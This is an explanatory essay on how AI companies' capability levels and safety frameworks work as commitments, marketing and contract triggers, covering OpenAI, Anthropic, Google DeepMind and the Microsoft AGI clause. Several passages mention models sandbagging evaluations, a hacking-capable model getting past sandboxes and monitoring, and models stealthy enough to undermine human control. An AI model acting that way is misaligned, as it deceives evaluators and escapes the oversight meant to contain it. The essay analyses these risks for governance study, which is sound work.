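# How AI companies' capability levels work as commitments, marketing and contract triggers

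## What a capability level is, and the three kinds companies use

A capability level is a named step in a scheme that an AI company publishes or signs. A system's abilities determine which step it reaches, regardless of its size, cost or version number. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has several such schemes, and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) have their own. The steps have names like "Reasoners", "Expert AGI" or "Critical". AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, though the people who use the term have never agreed on a definition.

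AI companies borrowed the idea of levels from older fields. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) models its levels on those of driving automation. It notes that Anthropic took inspiration from the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when they handle germs. A driving level describes what a car can do, while a biosafety level prescribes precautions. AI companies use levels in both ways, and have added a third use, as contract milestones that trigger transfers of money or rights.

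### Scales, thresholds and contract milestones

A progress scale is a list of levels that describes progress towards AGI but doesn't require the company to do anything when it reaches one. OpenAI shared such a scale with its staff in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, listed the five levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company's systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

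Safety frameworks attach duties to capability levels. A safety framework is a company document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. A capability threshold is the point at which further safeguards are required. The company is making an if-then commitment: if a stated capability appears, it will take a stated precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human guidance. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as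 an agent.

In a contract, a level works as a trigger, meaning that reaching it changes the parties' rights or duties. The best-known case is the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, an early investor and commercial partner. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end or change once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 to April 2026. That month, the two companies made their remaining payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the clause.

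GPT-6 Astra shows how much these uses can differ for a single model. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 as the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. Along with that designation, OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. At the briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, also told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but this remark created no obligations. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger behind it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A year earlier, a formal declaration could have put some of Microsoft's rights at stake.

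### Four questions for every scheme

Levels with similar names can have very different consequences, so a level's name is a poor guide to what it does. It is more useful to ask who wrote the definition, who makes the declaration (the formal decision that a system has reached the level), what follows from it, and who can enforce those consequences.

The companies' own documents define the levels used in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers capabilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership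 accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) fit the word "level" less well, because since October 2024 an ASL has been a tier of safeguards matched to a model's dangerous capabilities rather than a class of model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used ASLs as standards the company had to meet. The 2026 version keeps the label only for the safeguards on existing models, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones.

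| Scheme | Who wrote the definition | Who declares the level reached | What follows | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, informally | No stated duty | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Its researchers | No appointed judge; the researchers rated existing systems themselves | No stated duty | Nobody |
| Anthropic's ASLs | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Until February 2026, stronger safeguards or a pause; now the label only describes present safeguards | Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have oversight roles; regulators in part |
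| OpenAI's High and Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | A board committee oversees; regulators in part |
| Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels | Google | Google, by its own assessment, with outside experts as needed | A response plan, usually with tighter security and deployment controls | Google's internal governance; regulators in part |
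| The AGI clause (ended April 2026) | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI; from October 2025 an independent expert panel had to verify | Some of Microsoft's rights ended or changed | Either company, as a party to the contract |

In the first five rows, the company that builds the system also wrote the definition and judges whether the system meets it. Only the AGI clause gave a say to another party with money at stake, and only that clause required an outside panel to confirm the declaration. It is also the only one of the six schemes that its owners have scrapped outright.

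It is unclear how far regulators can hold companies to their capability levels. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and the document gives outsiders no right to sue. But governments have since used such frameworks as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic also handles SB 53's legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so regulators may read a different text from the one that made the levels famous.

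### "Most economically valuable work"

Two of the six schemes depend on the meaning of AGI and involve OpenAI's own definition, which is older than any of them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One merit of this definition is that it concerns what a system achieves and leaves aside whether the system thinks or feels. Morris and colleagues also grant that economic value offers a potential yardstick. But the Charter sets no test for whether a system meets the definition and names no one to decide.

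Anyone writing the test would first have to decide what "most" counts. If office work made up 40 per cent of a country's working hours and 60 per cent of its wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work, and at nothing else, would be AGI measured by wages but not by hours. The tester would also have to decide whether to count manual work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company shut its robotics division in 2021, but the Charter does not exclude it.

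A comparison with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. An average worker is easier to match than the specialist an employer would hire. On the Google DeepMind scale, a system is Competent if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and Exceptional if it reaches the 99th percentile. Google DeepMind's researchers match many published definitions of AGI to Competent but put OpenAI's closer to Exceptional, so two people using different definitions could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

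Economic value is also difficult to use as a measure of capability. Morris and colleagues point out that law, ethics or social custom may prevent a capable system from being deployed, in which case its earnings would understate its ability. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. The measure also changes over time, because once a machine does a task for almost nothing, the task's price tends to fall, and so does its share of what counts as valuable work.

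These details of the definition matter because commitments depend on it. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition, which is a forecast of an event it provides no way to detect. Microsoft's rights also depended on AGI, and a contract, as Willison remarks, needs something more concrete. According to The Decoder, which relayed reporting by *The Information*, the two companies combined wording close to the Charter's with a requirement that the systems generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. An accountant can check that figure, but it measures commercial success, and a company could reach it by selling a fairly modest system to a very large number of customers.

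OpenAI's five levels did little to clarify what counts as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, and Axios warned that "human-level problem solving" might prove as hard to specify as AGI itself. Researchers have since tried to replace economic value with measures of cognition. *A Definition of AGI*, by a large group from universities and AI organisations, contains one quantified proposal. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made another in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes scoring systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, to produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues wrote that the field still had no clear framework for measuring progress towards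 AGI, almost eight years after the Charter.

### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does or what its makers allow. Testers give the system tasks, score the results and infer from the score whether it has the ability that concerns them. The inference is the weak step. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nobody can responsibly test that from start to finish, so OpenAI uses stand-ins, including questions written by specialists on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For its automated tests, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. It can follow up with what it calls deep dives, in which experts probe the model by hand or outside groups run laboratory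 studies. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence together, and no single score determines its decision.

Test scores can be too high or too low. A model may score too high because the questions, or close copies of them, appeared in its training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test items and an independent auditor. On a progress scale, inflated scores are the main concern because a high score makes the company look good. For dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is the more serious error. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may show only that the testers did not get the best out of it.

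Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability, so OpenAI tests versions that hardly ever refuse. Testers can also underestimate a model by allowing too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but someone who can make twenty independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of policy changes that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

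Outsiders may also try harder than the testers did. Google acknowledges this and concludes that its assessments need a margin of caution, except for AI research. It doubts that anyone will put much more effort than Google itself into using its models for that purpose, so there it can also look at how much the models are speeding up its own work. After a company has finished testing, people also keep improving the software around a model, such as the tools it can call and the programs that break a long job into steps. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also allows for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use. If better elicitation cannot overcome that, OpenAI says it would fall back on a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

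This is why companies often speak of ruling a level out. Google sets alert thresholds that a model should hit before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI began its precautions for Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, before it had finished its assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that it wouldn't be relying on those assessments alone.

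## The case that levels are commitments

The people who designed safety thresholds meant them as promises that a company makes before it knows whether it will have to keep them. METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out an early version of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each developer to write down how capable a model it could safely handle with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, generalized it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His if-then commitments include a promise to delay release or further development if the company needs time to prepare its precautions.

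Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious novice through making and releasing such a weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. He imagines a novice with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The "then" is that the developer should not release the model until a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, or even store it until terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

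### Why people who disagree about the danger can sign

People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can both accept a commitment like that. The worried signatories expect strong protections soon, while the sceptics expect to pay for some testing and little else. METR likewise hoped to win over both supporters of a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry.

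But the argument works only if both sides accept the same test result. METR adds this condition, saying the scheme works if the evaluations are accurate enough. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has the dangerous capability, and that people who think the danger is huge and close may find no version of the scheme cautious enough. So an if-then commitment probably doesn't end the disagreement, but it does replace an argument about forecasts with one about a particular model, which people can test.

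A written threshold also helps a company prepare in advance. If its forecasters expect a dangerous capability in two years, its security team knows how long it has to get ready. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and red teaming (attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses), had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. OpenAI has committed to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. Both accounts come from the companies, which have commercial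 reasons to guard their models anyway, but early preparation is what we would expect to see if levels work as commitments.

Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safeguards because they can't release strong models without them. The dates are consistent with this. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its framework that December. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, dates Google DeepMind's framework to 17 May 2024. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which risks to track. But competition may not be the main reason the policies are similar. METR was consulting several parties on such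 policies in 2023, and Karnofsky was privately encouraging companies to adopt them, so the companies may have been taking the same advice. It is also much easier to copy a rival's format than to match its precautions.

METR and Karnofsky are most confident that the policies will help lawmakers, because companies can try out tests and safeguards faster than a legislature can, and regulators can then keep what works. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable with industry standards and outside audits after one or two years, and regulation perhaps as soon as two years on. Neither he nor METR thought voluntary promises would be enough. METR edited its page in October 2023 to make this clearer, after readers worried that people would see the policies as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky thinks the law should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

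Both also allowed for an exception. A careful company that stops while careless ones carry on may leave the world no safer, so METR suggested letting a developer continue if it judged the risk from others unacceptable and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. This requirement was presumably meant to discourage companies from using the exception, since few chief executives would want to make that announcement.

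METR said a good policy should cover five things: the capabilities that mark the limit, the protections in place, the tests, the response if a model passes the limit, and a way for others to check that the company has kept its promises. The three best-known frameworks cover all five in some form, but they differ widely in how much they fix in advance.

### Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 addressed catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic reserved ASL-1 for plainly harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little risk because those abilities are still unreliable or offer little more than a search engine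 does. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level had two sets of precautions. Anthropic needed the containment measures in place to train and keep a model, since a thief could strip out its safety training. It also needed the deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. For ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. World-class experts also had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least dozens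 of hours for each topic.

The policy was most exact about when to test. Anthropic measured training in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to leave a sixfold safety margin, so if they first gave a warning at an effective compute of C, real danger would begin at 6C. In the worst case, a model is just below C at one test and triggers no warning. By the next test it has reached almost 4C, which is still below 6C by a factor of 1.5. But the sixfold margin was a design target, and nobody had yet built an ASL-3 model to check it against.

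If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would stop training and investigate. If the test proved oversensitive, Anthropic would have to replace it and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights, and the chief executive and head of security would meet immediately with others to consider deleting them. If Anthropic discovered after releasing a model that it was more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop supplying new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones.

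The duty to pause followed from this design. Anthropic wrote that its commitment to the scheme "implies" pausing or delaying whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to comply, and its announcement used the phrase "implicitly requires". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

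Two further terms made the 2023 text unusually strict. Anthropic would substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It also refused to count other companies' models in the background risk, because a dangerous model elsewhere would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, though it has since rewritten much of the policy.

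### OpenAI's thresholds, with High cybersecurity in full

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. OpenAI is studying another five areas, including sandbagging and nuclear and radiological weapons, but has not set thresholds for them yet. It moved persuasion, which the earlier version covered, to its other policies.

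OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". Every covered model goes through the automated tests before release, and staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen, the protection against it, the evidence that the protections work and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

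The High threshold for cybersecurity shows how specific these thresholds are. OpenAI says a model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" in either of two ways. One is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", which means running a whole attack on a decently defended system. The other is "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which means finding flaws that matter in practice and turning them into working attacks. Testers could disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened", but they can tell from the wording what to try.

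The main concern behind this threshold is that a model could supply the skilled labour that now limits the number of cyberattacks. Familiar kinds of attack could then multiply and upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI also lists the risk that a model that hacks well and can work for long periods without human direction might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that the company uses to contain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks.

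OpenAI's guidelines for a model rated High in cybersecurity have four parts. The company must protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard. It needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to customers. Before using the model on a large scale internally, it needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the possibility that the model itself pursues harmful ends. It should also contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. The High threshold for biology and chemistry has no requirement about misalignment, so a High rating in those fields need not affect how OpenAI's own staff use a model, while a High rating in cybersecurity does.

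An appendix describes what would count as meeting these standards. For misuse, OpenAI has to show that at least one of three claims covers each plausible known route to severe harm. The claims are that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (ways of getting round refusals), that monitors catch abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, OpenAI could argue that the model can't act on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. The security controls include strict limits on who can reach the weights, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits.

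The appendix sets no pass marks for the safeguards against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI says its examples are not a definitive checklist, and it chooses a measure of success for each safeguard when it prepares each release. An outsider can therefore tell from the framework what kind of argument OpenAI must give the public for a High model, but can't tell beforehand how strong that argument has to be.

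OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Like METR's proposed exception, these conditions require the company to explain itself publicly. They are looser than Anthropic's 2023 rule, under which a rival's dangerous model did not justify relaxing safeguards.

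### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, has five of these levels, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation (which Google labels exploratory), the acceleration of AI research, and the full automation of AI research. The same version added two lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

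When a model hits an alert threshold, Google's response usually involves safeguards, but Google may only move the threshold if the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk remains acceptable. A model that has reached the level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body ordinarily has to accept that argument before external release. For the AI research levels, it also has to accept the argument before high-risk use inside the company.

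Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends level "2+" for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, 3 for accelerated AI research and 4 for automated AI research. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that Google's framework did not match particular safeguards to particular levels, and these recommendations partly fill that gap. But they are addressed to the whole industry, and Google thinks they will do limited good unless everyone follows them. Google can also accept weaker security for its own model if that security is at least as good as what protects similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The clause allowing this has none of the conditions in OpenAI's, such as announcing the change and staying more protective than the rival.

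Google's thresholds vary widely in precision. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Google could check this because it has such teams and knows what they cost. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This describes a result without specifying the ability that would produce it, so two careful testers could easily reach different answers. OpenAI's High threshold gives testers more guidance.

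### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its first framework, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Until then, only a few developers had chosen to adopt such frameworks. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. Their frameworks were due by a summit in France in early 2025.

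The Seoul commitments made it standard for companies to promise publicly not to build certain models, including companies that had never published such a promise. They also asked for a limit on risk, which is harder to set than a limit on capability. A company can describe what a dangerous model does without saying how much risk it would accept once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's framework requires it to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and Google's to reduce them to "an acceptable level", but neither company defines its phrase with a number. Each signatory also set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting quite different levels of risk.

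Four more companies have since joined the original sixteen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, counts twelve companies with published frameworks. They include the three discussed above, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories as having published no framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Twelve out of twenty is a mediocre result, because publishing a document is about the easiest promise in the Seoul text to keep, and the easiest for outsiders to check. Still, only three companies had detailed frameworks when Karnofsky wrote his primer in September 2024.

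### How much the texts promise

A company can publish a framework without binding itself to much. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, tried to measure how much OpenAI's text requires. They borrowed a method from affordance theory, the study of what objects let people do. In its terms, a low fence discourages people from crossing a field, while a high wall refuses them. They sorted the framework's provisions for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. Only a demand or a refusal leaves no choice. Separately, they compared the risks OpenAI tracks with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

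They found many requests in the framework but almost nothing stronger. It does not prioritize evaluating 21 of the 24 categories, and by their reading it does not demand an evaluation of any. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without it. The one refusal they identified works against caution, because it prevents the advisory group from blocking the leadership by delaying. They also argue that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, since version 2 dropped that label and requires no extra safeguards below High. They conclude that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation.

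That conclusion follows partly from the method. One reason Coggins and colleagues give is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no policy could require anything, however strict its wording. Anthropic's 2023 policy would presumably fail too, even with its commitment to pause. Statutes and contracts are also only text until a court or regulator enforces them. The count of 21 categories is less damning than it sounds, because the MIT catalogue includes risks such as toxic content and inequality, which OpenAI never meant this framework to cover. Not requiring extra safeguards for a Medium model is also different from encouraging its release. The study is more convincing about particular clauses. The framework's text does show, for example, that a High rating doesn't prevent OpenAI from releasing a model over its own experts' objections. Coggins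 and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one company's framework and did not systematically study how it interacts with regulation.

A more limited criticism, and I think a more damaging one for OpenAI's text, appears in

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not make clear how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The High cybersecurity threshold supports this conclusion. It is fairly concrete about when it applies, but what OpenAI must then do depends on standards of success that the company sets for itself at each release.

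*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies by grading all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 judgements. A framework can earn partial credit, which avoids the all-or-nothing problem in Coggins and colleagues' approach. The criteria come from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. This is a demanding standard, because those industries have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, while AI developers are writing rules for systems that nobody has built yet.

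### The defence of judgment

Defenders of the frameworks reply that nobody can yet write the missing details, so someone has to use judgment. Anthropic made this point in 2023, when it compared its scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". The scheme was modeled on biosafety levels, which cover germs that already exist, but the higher ASLs had to cover AI systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI bases its findings on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that releasing frameworks early and improving them through iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. A company that waited for a finished science of evaluation might have no thresholds when it first needed them.

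Mechanical rules would also lead to mistakes, because a test score can be misleadingly high or low. METR worried in 2023 about tests that constantly raise false alarms, and Anthropic's procedure for replacing an oversensitive test dealt with the same problem.

This argument is a good defence of leaving future levels undefined, but a weaker defence of vague standards for capabilities that companies already expect. It also doesn't explain why the company should be the only judge. A hurried team could use the discretion meant for misleading scores to ignore an inconvenient one, and the framework's wording wouldn't show the difference. METR's answer was accountability, and the frameworks do contain promises that outsiders can check. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each tracked category, its reasons for going ahead and the safeguards for any model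 above High, though it may redact or summarise some of this. A missing report is much easier to spot than a weak safeguard, so the frameworks probably bind companies more tightly on procedure than on how safe a model has to be.

Leaving gaps to fill later also works only if the company fills them before the capability arrives. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each level before training models at the level below. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 only that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical, a decision it explained in *Path to Astra*.

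## The case that levels are marketing

Critics of capability levels start with the schemes that, unlike safety frameworks, require nothing of the companies that write them. If a company defines a level, decides for itself when it has reached it and has no obligations afterwards, announcing the level costs almost nothing and may bring in money. Customers, investors and the engineers it would like to hire take the announcement as a sign that the company is ahead. The announcement can have this effect and still be true, but critics complain that outsiders can't tell a true one from a false one, because the company chooses both the wording and the evidence.

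OpenAI has used the term AGI with both customers and staff. According to Fortune (2025), its head of sales named her team the "AGI Sherpas", and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!" Other companies have used the term too. Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to building "full general intelligence" for its next generation of products, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI, said it might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes AGI as a term from technical papers whose meaning has since shifted. This shift helps sellers, because a sales team can use the same word as a researcher and mean something different.

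### Two progress scales

OpenAI presented its five levels to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg published them that week, with definitions from an OpenAI document, and reported that the company planned to share the scale with investors and others outside the company. Goldman reported that an OpenAI spokesperson explained the levels to the press, so the company probably didn't mind the publicity. The table lists OpenAI's levels beside those that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023.

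| Step | OpenAI's levels | Google DeepMind's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots: AI with conversational language | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3 | Agents: systems that can take actions | Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention | Exceptional, earlier called Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile |
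| 5 | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization | Superhuman: better than every person |

Levels with the same number on the two scales are not equivalent, because Google DeepMind's scale measures how well a system performs, while OpenAI's lists kinds of work. It also isn't obvious that those kinds of work come in that order. Many people without a doctorate act on their own initiative every day, and a taxi company or a grocery chain can run for decades without inventing anything. An AI system could plausibly do the work of such an organization (level 5) before it could aid an inventor (level 4). This is a serious flaw in a measuring instrument, but the scale still works well as a slide for investors because it turns an uncertain research programme into five numbered steps.

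The definitions are also loose. OpenAI told staff that a level 2 Reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. A company could defend either answer about whether a model qualifies, since "basic" suggests an easy test but "doctorate" suggests a hard one. Goldman suspected that the vagueness was deliberate, because OpenAI could say it was on the verge of level 2 and appear to be keeping up with its rivals without alarming anyone. This is a reporter's guess about motive, with no internal document to support it. Axios thought it was good that a company spending billions on AGI was trying to define it, but worried that the industry was only moving its "hand-waving" from one set of words to another.

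If OpenAI designed the levels as advertising, though, it has made surprisingly little use of them. *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched OpenAI's most important model of 2026, doesn't mention them, although several of its claims would fit. It calls Astra the best model in the world at using a computer, which is level 3 work. It also credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. That would seem to fit level 4, a system that "can aid in invention". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to claiming level 4 before the launch. In a press profile quoted in *GPT 6*, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", but he called this "a very AGI-like thing", using the older and better-known term instead of the levels.

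Altman's sales pitch for Astra even resembles level 5, AI that does the work of an organization. He told Axios that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", a remark quoted in The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. A reader who remembers the five levels might well take that as a description of level 5, but his examples fell well short of that. In one, a person had used an earlier model to write some software and sold it to 50 people at around $500 a month.

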